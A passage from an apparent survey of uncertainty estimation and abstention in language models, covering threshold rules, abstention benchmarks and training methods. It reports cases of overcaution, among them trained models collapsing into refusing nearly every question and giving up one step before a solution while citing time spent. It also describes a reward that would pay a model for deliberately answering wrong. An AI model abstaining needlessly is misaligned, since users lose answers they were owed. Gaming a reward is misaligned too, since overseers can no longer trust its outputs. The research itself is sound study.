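Different models may make different mistakes. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, replaced ten samples from one model with two from each of five models, and measured how far a model's answers differed in meaning from the group's. This improved error detection on average in all ten of their main tests. In a separate test on SimpleQA, comparing models raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is still a weak signal.

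The comparison works best when a question has one right answer and the models' wrong answers differ from one another. It works less well when the models have learned different facts. If only one of the five models has learned an obscure fact, the other four will contradict it, and its right answer will look doubtful.

Models from different developers also share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer, and that accurate models did so more often. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that errors in rough numerical estimates had a correlation of 0.91 between two estimates from the same model and 0.59 between estimates from different models. At those correlations, 30 estimates from one model carry about as much information as 1.1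 independent ones, and 30 from different models about as much as 1.65.

A vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, and the best of them scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but 15 random guesses at a four-option question would include the right option about 99% of the time.

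### Showing the reader two candidates

Some questions have more than one right answer because they have more than one meaning. Azizi's example is "What is the capital of South Africa?", which has three valid answers, depending on the branch of government. Similarly, if asked where Michael Jordan studied, a system could reply that the machine-learning researcher earned his doctorate at the University of California, San Diego, and that the basketball player attended the University of North Carolina. The reader knows which man the question was about, so stating each man's profession is enough to identify the right answer.

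Giving two candidates is useful here because the reader has information that the system lacks. Readers seldom have such information when the candidates are rival answers about the same person. Someone who asks where the potter Helen Marsh was born and receives "Leeds or Hull" usually can't tell which is right, so one answer with a warning is more useful.

To respond appropriately, a system has to distinguish an ambiguous question from a gap in its knowledge. Azizi's method has the model write five clarified versions of the question and answer each one ten times. If the answers agree within each version but differ between versions, the question is probably ambiguous. If they vary within a single version, the model probably lacks the knowledge to answer. However, the method's measure of ambiguity separated ambiguous questions from clear ones with an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.63. Comparing the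 profession, dates and place attached to each candidate, as in the identity check on search results, may more reliably show that two answers concern different people.

The benefit to readers is mostly an inference, because neither Azizi nor Li and colleagues showed their sets to people. Li and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Cresswell and colleagues, *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, but in connection with tasks that have a fixed list of labels, which differ from choosing between two namesakes. A direct test would give readers questions with ambiguous names and show them one answer, two bare answers, or two answers with the professions attached. It should include questions that the system had already answered correctly, because a second candidate could also draw readers away from a right answer.

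## Deciding when to abstain and measuring the result

If neither the system nor the reader can choose between the candidate answers, the system can abstain. For example, it would reply "I don't know" when a user asks where the potter Helen Marsh was born. That spares the user an error if the model was about to answer "Hull", but it withholds the right answer if the model was about to answer "Leeds". How readily a system should abstain depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

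### The threshold rule

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and an error costs *L* points. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, giving it earns on average

$$p - (1-p)L$$

The system should answer only when this is above zero, which means when

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

A 3-point penalty for errors therefore sets the threshold at 75%. At that confidence, the system gives three right answers for every wrong one, so it gains three points and loses three. Penalties of 1 and 9 points set thresholds of 50% and 90%. With no penalty, as in ordinary accuracy scoring, the threshold is 0%, so guessing never lowers the score. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, credits the rule to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on recognition errors.

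The builder has to choose *L*, and the right value varies with the question. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift. Abstaining can also inconvenience the user, who then has to look elsewhere. If abstaining loses *A* points, the threshold falls to (*L* − *A*)/(1 + *L*), which is 62.5% when *L* is 3 and *A* is 0.5.

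A builder can use the same arithmetic to decide what to do when a check rejects an answer. At Gemma's rates on trivia, if 95% of first answers are right, about 54% of rejected answers are also right. Abstaining on them raises the score only if the penalty for an error is more than about 1.2 points (0.54/0.46). If 75.5% of first answers are right, only 16% of rejected answers are, and abstaining raises the score once the penalty exceeds about 0.2 points. A rejection can therefore justify abstaining in one system but not in another, even if the check is equally good in both.

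How well a threshold works depends on the confidence reports it uses. The two invented systems from the discussion of calibration show how it can fail. System A reports 70% for every answer, so it declines every question at a threshold of 75% and answers every question at 50%. System B reports 92% even when it is wrong, so at a threshold of 75% it still gives all its wrong answers.

### Coverage against errors

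Raising the threshold lowers coverage, the share of questions that the system answers. For example, a hypothetical, perfectly calibrated model answering 1,000 questions might be 95% confident on 400 of them, 80% on 200, 60% on 200 and 30% on the last 200.

| Threshold | Coverage | Wrong answers given | Error rate among answers given | Right answers withheld | Score if an error costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
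| none | 100% | 280 | 28% | 0 | −120 |
| 50% | 80% | 140 | 17.5% | 60 | 240 |
| 75% | 60% | 60 | 10% | 180 | 360 |
| 90% | 40% | 20 | 5% | 340 | 320 |

With a penalty of 3 points per error, the score is highest at the 75% threshold, as the rule predicts. Raising the threshold to 90% prevents 40 more errors but withholds 160 more right answers, so it would improve the score only if the penalty were more than 4 points.

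At a threshold of 75%, the error rate in this example is 10% rather than 25%, because most of the answers the system gives have confidence well above the threshold. The error rate keeps falling as the threshold rises, so a builder who looked only at that column of the table would keep raising the threshold until the system answered hardly anything.

### Answering twice and abstaining on disagreement

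For the *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple way to decide when to abstain. The model answers the question twice, independently, then sees both answers and judges whether they are consistent. The system gives the first answer if they are and abstains otherwise.

The researchers ran this check in February 2026 on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions, using four of the best models then available. At first the prompt contained only the question, with no scoring rule. The error rates below are differences between published scores, so rounding could put them off by about a point.

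| Model | Right, without the check | Right, with the check | Wrong, without the check | Wrong, with the check | Share of right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% | 8% |

Across the four systems, the check prevented between 10 and 32 errors per 100 questions and withheld between 3 and 13 right answers. It did worst on Gemini 3 Pro, where it withheld about one right answer for every two errors it prevented. Even there, the check improves the score if an error loses more than about half a point. But if the systems are ranked by accuracy, all four look worse with the check.

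In many of the withheld cases, one of the two answers was probably right and the other wrong. A system that kept both as candidates could search for evidence before abstaining. The check also missed errors that the model made twice, which is presumably why 9% to 20% of the questions still got a wrong answer.

### What changes when the prompt states the scoring rule

Kalai and colleagues then added the scoring rule to each question, expressed as a reward for abstaining. A right answer scored 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention *t*, where *t* was 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9. Answering gives a higher expected score than abstaining only when the probability of being right is above *t*, so these rewards set the same thresholds as penalties of 1, 3 and 9 for a wrong answer.

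With an error costing 1, the score is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, given here per 100 questions.

| Model | Rule hidden, without the check | Rule hidden, with the check | Rule stated, without the check | Rule stated, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43 | 52 | 46 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 28 | 18 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | 2 | 21 | 22 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 14 | 14 | 17 |

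Stating the rule in the prompt raised every model's score, with the largest gain, 20 points, for Grok 4 without the check. The check also helped every model, whether or not the prompt stated the rule. So the penalty makes abstention worthwhile, and stating it allows the model to consider it when deciding whether to answer.

In a fourth version of the prompt, the models were told never to abstain and to guess if unsure. The check was then used to pick the better of the two answers, which raised accuracy by one or two points. Kalai and colleagues conclude that when the rule is stated, the technique improves scores at every penalty, including none. This is true of the technique as a whole, but with no penalty the gain came from choosing between answers rather than from abstaining.

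The instruction to guess also raised Claude Opus 4.5 from 37% right to 46%, so by default it had withheld about a fifth of the right answers it could have given. The article breaks down all the responses for two smaller OpenAI models.

| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, rule hidden | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5 mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
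| o4-mini, rule hidden | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

When GPT-5 mini had to guess, its accuracy rose by 5.8 points, but it also gave wrong answers to another 55.9% of the questions, so only about one in eleven of the extra guesses was right. It was right to decline those questions under the threshold rule, unless the penalty for an error is less than about a tenth of a point. It was also more accurate than o4-mini once both had the same instruction, so its lower score under the hidden rule reflected caution rather than a lack of knowledge.

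When the penalty for an error was 3 or 9, all four larger models scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better to decline every question. With one exception, they abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not nearly enough.

Users also seldom give a confidence threshold, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, so a test that states none is closer to ordinary use.

### Whether models follow a stated threshold

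A model that abstains more when its prompt includes a scoring rule may be applying the threshold, or it may be reacting to the mention of abstaining. Moon ran tests to distinguish these explanations in November 2026. The main tests covered four small open models (OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 2 7B, Tulu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B), with three versions of each from successive stages of post-training. Moon used the wording from the *Nature* article, varied the threshold, and in half the conditions added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

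The table gives the share of 500 factual questions that the models declined. Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 are larger models that Moon tested separately.

| Model | Rule only, threshold 50% | Rule only, threshold 90% | Rule and added line, 50% | Rule and added line, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 versions | 24% | 19% | 93% | 92% |
| OLMo 3 7B, released version | 80% | 68% | 97% | 98% |
| Tulu 3 8B, released version | 8% | 3% | 82% | 78% |
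| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 19% | 63% | 66% |
| Phi-4 | 17% | 14% | 38% | 41% |

The added line had a very large effect, and the threshold had almost none. Without the line, the 12 versions abstained slightly less at a 90% threshold than at 50%, although a higher threshold should make them abstain more.

The decisions on individual questions were also inconsistent. A model with a fixed confidence in each answer cannot decline a question at one threshold and then answer it at a higher one. Under the rule alone, decisions across five thresholds were incompatible with any fixed confidence for an average of 13.5% of the questions, and for 40.1% with one version. Moon notes that stating a threshold might change how confident a model is, which would explain some of these reversals.

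With the line added, abstention was so high that it had little room to rise. A model that was less than 50% confident in every answer would also behave this way without breaking the rule, but its confidence would be badly calibrated. OLMo 3 declined 483 of the 500 questions at the 50% threshold. Its best guesses on those were right 32% of the time, so it withheld roughly 155 right answers. Phi-4 had plenty of room to abstain more, but its abstention rate hardly changed.

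Other changes of wording also affected abstention more than the threshold did. With the threshold at 75%, two paraphrases of the rule produced abstention rates of 35% and 10%. Telling the model to say "I don't know" when it didn't know the answer, without giving a threshold, produced a rate of 55%.

Moon then tested whether the models could apply a threshold when they did not have to estimate their own confidence. For each of 50 questions, Moon gave the model its answer, the probability that the answer was right and the rule, then asked whether to answer or abstain. Moon's measure of responsiveness is 0 for a model that ignores the threshold and 1 for one that switches between answering and abstaining exactly where it should. A model that switched gradually around the right points could score about 0.2. The 12 versions averaged 0.037.

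Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 complicate that result because they relied partly on their own assessment of the answer instead of the stated probability. Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 did much better, at 0.46 and 0.31, but as the table shows, this ability did not carry over to decisions about their own answers.

Moon tested no leading commercial model, and larger models seem to respond more to stated thresholds. The four models in the *Nature* experiment generally abstained more at higher thresholds. Their response may still be imprecise. In a 2026 study by Dharshan Kumaran and others, which Moon cites, GPT-4o declined 47% of questions when the stated threshold was only 10%. In another study Moon cites, models made better choices when they answered, estimated their confidence and weighed the expected payoffs in separate steps.

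### Applying the threshold outside the model

A builder can avoid relying on the model's arithmetic by having ordinary software compare the confidence with the threshold. Moon tried this with the probability each model gave to "true" when asked whether its answer was correct. Moon first used questions with known answers to convert that number into a realistic probability. The software then gave the answer only if the converted probability was above the threshold. The table compares this method with the prompt containing both the rule and the added line, averaged over the 12 versions.

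| Threshold | Coverage, prompt | Coverage, software | Accuracy of answers given, prompt | Accuracy of answers given, software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 46% | 82% | 71% |
| 75% | 9% | 17% | 84% | 82% |
| 90% | 8% | 4% | 81% | 89% |

By design, the software's coverage falls as the threshold rises. At a 50% threshold, its answers were less accurate than those obtained with the prompt, but it gave over six times as many. With one point deducted per error, it scored about 18 points per 100 questions, compared with 5 for the prompt. At 75%, there was no clear difference between the two. At 90%, neither method did much better or worse than declining every question, because these models' answers seldom warranted that much confidence.

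The conversion is essential. With a 3-point penalty for each error, using OLMo 3 7B's unconverted numbers to decide when to abstain lost 0.89 points per question. A conversion based on 100 questions with known answers still did slightly worse than declining every question, and one based on 200 did slightly better.

Those questions also have to resemble the ones users will ask. Moon based the conversion on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and applied it to PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects. At the 75% threshold, the software answered 29% of the questions and scored lower than if it had declined them all. When the conversion was based on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, the software was too cautious, which did less harm.

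### Announcing payoffs in the prompt

A builder who leaves the decision to the model can give it more guidance than a bare threshold. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) used a single prompt to ask the model for its confidence, tell it the payoffs for a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention, and list principles such as telling the truth and not assuming things without evidence. In the main test, the payoffs were +1, −1 and +0.4. If *p* is the probability that the answer is right, answering has a higher expected payoff than abstaining only when *p* − (1 − *p*) is above 0.4, which means *p* must be above 70%.

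The test also estimated how many right answers a model withheld. After each abstention, the model had to give its best guess, and a right guess counted as a withheld right answer. This count is an estimate because a model that has just declined a question may guess differently than if it had answered at first.

Zong and colleagues used questions from PopQA to compare I-CALM with two alternatives. The first simply invited the model to say "I don't know" when uncertain. The second used software to rank answers by stated confidence and give only the highest-ranked ones, matching the number of answers I-CALM gave.

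| Model | Method | Coverage | Error rate among answers given | Share of right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | invitation | 29.0% | 22.0% | 53.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | software | 56.4% | 32.3% | 17.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | I-CALM | 56.4% | 35.5% | 19.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | invitation | 70.4% | 32.5% | 16.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | software | 70.6% | 33.0% | 14.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | I-CALM | 70.6% | 32.2% | 12.1% |
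| Llama 3 8B | invitation | 0.2% | 12.1% | 99.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | software | 44.7% | 57.1% | 36.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | I-CALM | 44.7% | 51.5% | 19.5% |

The invitation to abstain shows why coverage and withheld answers should be reported with the error rate. Of the three methods, it gave GPT-5 mini the lowest error rate, but the model also lost more than half of its right answers, and Llama declined almost every question.

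Zong and colleagues score each method by taking the share of would-be errors it withheld and subtracting the share of right answers it withheld. I-CALM scored 28.7% higher than the software on average. Most of that gain came from Llama, where I-CALM scored 78% higher. It scored 16% higher on Gemini, but the software did better on GPT-5 mini. I-CALM also works without questions whose answers are known, although a builder would want some to check the result.

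When the researchers removed the request for a confidence level, GPT-5 mini's coverage fell from 56% to 25%, and it became worse at choosing which questions to decline. When they removed the payoffs instead, coverage rose to 76%, and the error rate among its answers rose from 36% to 43%.

But the model did not calculate with the payoffs. Zong and colleagues also gave GPT-5 mini extreme payoffs, apparently without the list of principles. The thresholds in the table follow from the payoffs.

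| Right / wrong / abstain | Threshold implied by the payoffs | Would-be errors withheld | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 / −1 / +0.4 | 70% | 48.1% | 10.0% |
| +100 / −1 / +0.4 | 1.4% | 40.0% | 5.8% |
| +1 / −100 / +0.4 | 99.4% | 47.4% | 9.4% |
| +1 / −1 / +40 | always abstain | 77.6% | 32.3% |

Making the penalty for errors a hundred times as large changed almost nothing, although a model that followed the payoffs would have answered only when nearly certain. With +40 for abstaining, the tested model should have declined every question, but it still gave about two-thirds of its right answers. Announced payoffs can therefore make a model more or less cautious, but the builder has to test the model to find the threshold it uses.

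### Reading the AA-Omniscience scores

Public leaderboards now measure abstention too, and their terms need careful reading. For *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) tell each model that it should answer only if it is confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong. A second model grades each response as right, partly right, wrong or not attempted. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses graded partly right, wrong or not attempted.

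Suppose a model gives 60 right answers and 10 wrong ones, and abstains 30 times. Its accuracy is 60% and its net score is 50. Its hallucination rate is 10 out of 40, or 25%, because the rate leaves out the right answers. The rate measures how often the model answers wrongly instead of abstaining when it fails to give a right answer. A user would read something false in only 10% of all responses.

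That can make a model look more or less reliable than it is. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, one of the lower rates. It must therefore have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, more than it answered correctly.

A model can also get a hallucination rate of zero by declining every question. An older version of the leaderboard, from September 2026, shows that Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, with the lowest rate, 1%. It most likely declined nearly every question it could not answer, which would be most questions for a model that small. Such a model earns little credit on the net score, because declining everything earns 0. However, Jackson and colleagues note that a score of 0 would have ranked fourth among the 36 models at launch, when only three scored above zero.

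The leading models have since improved. In the version 1.1 scores that Artificial Analysis had published by 1 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score (54), Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate.

Some figures that the summary omits can be calculated from those it gives. Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 11% and a net score of 54, so its accuracy *r* satisfies *r* − 0.11(100 − *r*) = 54, which gives about 59%. Gemini 4 Argon was not among the top three on net score, so its score was at most 46 and its accuracy at most about 48%.

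| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score | Score if an error costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | 11% | 54 | about 45 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 69% | 46 | about 2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | at most about 48% | at least about 2% | 4% | at most 46 | at most about 42 |

Claude Fable 5.1 gives the most correct answers but also guesses most often. Its hallucination rate is far higher than Claude 4.5 Haiku's was, but about three-quarters of the answers it gives are right, compared with fewer than half of Haiku's. The two models were given different versions of the test. Gemini 4 Argon declines to answer far more often than Fable, so it gives hardly any wrong answers but also many fewer right ones.

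Which of the three models is best depends on the penalty for an error. The net score subtracts one point per error, which implies a confidence threshold of 50% for answering. If the penalty is less than about half a point, Claude Fable 5.1 scores higher than Gemini 4 Carbon. Gemini 4 Argon could overtake Carbon only if the penalty were at least roughly 4 points. These comparisons rescore the same answers, and a model might answer differently if the prompt stated a different penalty.

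None of the three measures counts the right answers a model withholds, because an abstention scores the same whether the model would have guessed right or wrong. Gemini 4 Argon's low accuracy could therefore mean it knows less than Claude Fable 5.1 or that it declines questions it could answer. A builder choosing between them could ask for a best guess after each abstention, as Zong and colleagues did. If many of Argon's guesses were right, a lower threshold for answering would recover some of those answers. Otherwise, the system would need a better source of facts.

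## Training models to abstain

A prompt or an outside threshold changes when a system abstains without changing the model. Developers can also train the model to decline questions it would probably get wrong. The main risk is needless abstention, in which the model declines a question it could have answered correctly. As with a false rejection, the system withholds a correct answer.

### Sorting questions by what the model knows

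*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) argues that ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model to guess, because every training example supplies an answer whether or not the model knows it. The paper's method prepares the examples differently.

1. The model answers every question in a training set.
2. A program compares these answers with the correct ones and sorts the questions into those the model got right and those it got wrong.
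3. Each example keeps the correct answer and then asks whether the model is sure of it. The reply is "I am sure" for questions the model got right and "I am unsure" for the others.

After fine-tuning on these examples, the model outputs an answer followed by a label of "sure" or "unsure", and a system can abstain when the label is "unsure".

The experiments used LLaMA models from early 2023 and subjects left out of the training data. The score measured how well each model's confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones, with 100 as perfect. After training to abstain, LLaMA 13B scored 77.4 on new MMLU subjects, compared with 67.4 after ordinary fine-tuning. Smaller models benefited less consistently, and on another test LLaMA 7B did worse than with ordinary fine-tuning.

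On three sets of unanswerable questions, the R-Tuning models declined to answer 87% to 99% of the questions, while models with ordinary fine-tuning declined 1% to 35%. But these sets contained no answerable questions, so a model that declined everything would have scored 100%.

### Rewards for right answers, errors and abstentions

Reinforcement learning does not need "sure" and "unsure" labels. The model answers each training question several times, a program scores the responses, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The usual score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a wrong guess costs nothing. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, propose "reinforced hesitation", which adds a penalty λ for errors:

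$$R = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{right answer} \\ 0 & \text{“I don't know”} \\ -\lambda & \text{wrong answer} \end{cases}$$

By the threshold rule, a model earns the most if it answers only when its chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ). The researchers trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-4B on competition mathematics problems for each penalty λ.

| Penalty λ | Implied threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
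|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.3% | about 6% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% |

With no penalty for errors, the model almost always guessed. A penalty of 1 nearly halved its errors and reduced its right answers by less than one per 100 problems. Raising the penalty to 10 prevented another 3.5 errors per 100 problems but also eliminated about 25 right answers. The increase is worthwhile only if preventing an error is more than about seven times as valuable as giving a right answer.

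If the penalty for wrong answers is too high for a model, training makes it decline almost every question. On medical multiple-choice questions, a copy of Qwen3-1.7B trained with a penalty of 10 declined 99.6%. This may have been the best policy available to it, because at that penalty answering scores better than declining only when more than 91% of answers are right, and no copy trained with a lower penalty got more than 87% of its answers right.

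Refusal was clearly a mistake in another test, which used logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. The copy trained with a penalty of 20 declined every puzzle and earned no points. The copy trained with a penalty of 10 would have earned 0.56 points per puzzle under the same scoring, so a model of that size could have gained points by answering.

Training affected abstention much more than the prompt did. Before penalty training, raising the penalty stated in the prompt from 1 to 5 changed the medical model's abstention rate only from 6.6% to 5.9%. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single mathematics model with varying penalties stated in the prompt. Its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points across the penalties, compared with 34 points across the separately trained copies. Developers using this method therefore have to choose the penalty before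 training.

### Why training can collapse into refusal

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how a model can learn to refuse questions it answers well. Let *a* be the probability that the model answers and *q* the probability that its answer is right. The expected reward is *a*[(1 + λ)*q* − λ]. Training changes *a* by adjusting an internal score *v*, and the expected reward changes with *v* at the rate

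$$a(1-a)\,\bigl[(1+\lambda)q-\lambda\bigr]$$

The part in square brackets is positive when *q* is above the threshold, so training should then push the model towards answering. But as *a* approaches zero, so does the whole expression. A model that has almost stopped answering rarely receives the reward that would train it to start again. Developers usually add a term that pulls the model back towards its original behaviour, but that pull also contains the factor *a*(1 − *a*), so it fades too.

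Hard questions can start the collapse because the model uses many of the same parameters to decide whether to answer each question. If answering everything loses points on average, training can quickly raise the score by making the model decline more often on all questions, and the model stops answering easy ones too.

The researchers produced this collapse by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard factual questions. Within ten training steps, the median probability of attempting an easy question rather than abstaining fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less. The model still got 94% to 97% of the easy questions right when forced to answer. In a control run, the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the median stayed at 1.000.

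A single run with the 7B version of the model also collapsed within ten steps, then largely recovered after more than 6,000. During a collapse, the average reward rises from a negative number towards zero, which looks like progress to a developer who watches only that curve. Ordinary training may collapse less readily, because the researchers deliberately chose a mixture on which answering everything lost points, and the model had to choose between answering and refusing with its first token.

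Some training methods can also cancel the chosen penalty for wrong answers. They sample a group of *G* responses to each question, subtract the group's mean reward from each reward, and divide by the standard deviation. If one response is an answer and the rest are abstentions, the answer's rescaled reward is √(*G* − 1) if it is right and −√(*G* − 1) if it is wrong, neither of which depends on the penalty λ. When answers are this rare, a penalty of 9 has the same effect as a penalty of 1, and the confidence threshold for answering falls from 90% to 50%.

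As a remedy, Che and colleagues train the model to answer every question and report a confidence *c*, and leave abstention to software. With *Y* equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$\alpha Y + 1 - (Y-c)^2$$

The last part is highest on average when *c* equals the true chance of being right. On its own, it would encourage deliberate errors. A model with a 30% chance of being right averages 0.79 if it tries to answer correctly and reports 30%, but it gets 1 if it answers wrongly on purpose and reports 0%. With α set to 2, trying averages 1.39 and the deliberate error still gets 1.

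After this training, the 7B model had 98% coverage and 94% accuracy. The researchers used a simple classifier to read the model's confidence from its internal state, so the result does not show that a model would learn to state its confidence equally well in words.

### Adjusting abstention without training for it

*Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents TAPS, a method that separates improving accuracy from deciding when to abstain. TAPS first uses reinforcement learning to make the model more accurate, with no reward for abstaining. A confidence measure then scores each answer, and software withholds those below a threshold. The best measure overall was a probe, which requires access to the model's internal states.

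Researchers compared TAPS with three kinds of abstention training: R-Tuning; TruthRL, which gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error; and UCPO, which adjusts the value of abstaining during training. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on three sets of factual questions. To make the error rates comparable, they set the TAPS threshold to match the coverage of each method it was compared with.

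| Abstention training | Its error rate | Starting model with a probe | TAPS with a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than a probe on the same model before abstention training. TruthRL did better than that probe, but mainly because its training also made the model answer more questions correctly. It was no better at choosing which questions to decline than a threshold on semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's repeated answers to the same question differ in meaning.

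The researchers also tested TruthRL with two other rewards for abstaining. Across all three versions, TAPS had an error rate 1.5 points lower than TruthRL on average and did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. The whole advantage came from Qwen3-8B. On the other two models, TAPS roughly matched TruthRL, doing 0.3 points worse on average.

The clearer benefit of TAPS is that a builder can change the coverage without retraining. With TruthRL, changing the reward for an abstention from −0.5 to +0.5 should raise the threshold for answering from 25% to 75%, but coverage moved by less than five points in eight of nine combinations of model and question set.

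Mohamadi and colleagues got a different result on mathematics. When errors carried a penalty, their trained copies scored higher than a model that answered only when its stated confidence passed a threshold. The two studies used different tasks and confidence measures, so the conflict may mean only that a threshold needs a good confidence measure.

### Right answers that trained models withhold

Mohamadi and colleagues measured needless abstention by checking how the copy trained without a penalty had answered the questions that each cautious copy usually declined. The table's last column is calculated from their published counts.

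| Questions | Penalty λ | Abstentions that were needless | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1 | 34% | about 2% |
| Mathematics | 5 | 55% | about 8% |
| Mathematics | 10 | 75% | about 29% |
| Medicine, same source as training | 1 | 38% | about 36% |
| Medicine, same source as training | 2 | 44% | about 72% |
| Medicine, new source | 1 | 36% | about 16% |
| Medicine, new source | 2 | 45% | about 67% |

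The share of abstentions that were needless can differ greatly from the share of right answers lost (last two columns). With a penalty of 1, about a third of the abstentions were needless on both mathematics and medicine. The mathematics model seldom abstained, so it lost few right answers, while the medical model abstained on nearly half of its questions and lost over a third of its right answers. The medical figures partly reflect luck, because a random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time.

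About 16% of TruthRL's abstentions were on questions that the starting model had answered correctly. That is better than in the table, but the models and questions were different.

The cautious models' explanations for abstaining did not reliably indicate whether they could have answered. In one logic puzzle, the copy trained with a penalty of 10 followed the same reasoning as the copy trained without a penalty, then gave up one step before the solution, citing the time spent. In 59% of the 44 abstentions that the researchers read, the model cited time or effort.

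Asking again recovers some of these answers. On the logic puzzles, the copy trained with a penalty of 1 answered 77.5% correctly on a single attempt. Repeating the question after each abstention, for up to 64 attempts in all, raised correct answers to 92.5%, but also raised wrong answers from about 3% to 7%.

### Whether the training carries over

The medical models learned from short recall questions, with a median of 11 words, while the new source contained long descriptions of patients, with a median of 114. With a penalty of 2, 75.5% of the model's answers were correct on familiar questions and 72.8% on the new ones, so its selectivity largely carried over. Coverage, the share of questions answered, was less stable. With a penalty of 1, it rose from 54% on familiar questions to 76% on the new ones, although the copy trained without a penalty was about equally accurate on both sets.

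Both sets consist of multiple-choice medical questions, so this does not show how a model trained on medicine would handle history questions. Earlier work cited in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) found that abstention taught by fine-tuning on examples transfers poorly between subjects, and that further fine-tuning can weaken it. A builder who adapts a model trained to abstain to a new subject should therefore measure its abstention again afterwards.

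### Questions that have no answer

The questions discussed so far mostly have answers that the model may not know. Others have no definite answer, so declining them is never needless. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 35,000 such questions from 20 datasets. Some rest on a false premise, some ask about things nobody knows, and some omit a necessary detail. For example, a dog's owner asks how much of a drug to give and states the prescribed dose per kilogram, but not the dog's weight.

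The benchmark's main measure is recall, the share of these questions on which a model abstains. Pointing out what is missing counts as abstaining. Model size made almost no difference, even between Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters.

Training for reasoning made models worse at abstaining. The researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were made from: DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They did worse even on mathematics, where they often made up information missing from the question. Letting s1.1 reason for longer improved its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed flat or fell.

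The researchers suspect that rewarding only correct answers discourages abstention. In Tülu 3, a model family with a published version from each training stage, abstention recall generally rose in the early stages of post-training and fell after reinforcement learning with this kind of reward. The reasoning models also often expressed doubt in their written reasoning and then gave a firm answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but do not use it to abstain.

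These models are now old, and the evidence on newer ones is mixed. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested whether models would abstain when given robot instructions that called for it, such as requests involving a missing object. More reasoning reduced abstention across the GPT-5.4 family, and model size again mattered little. But gpt-5-thinking-mini, also a reasoning model, abstained often on SimpleQA.

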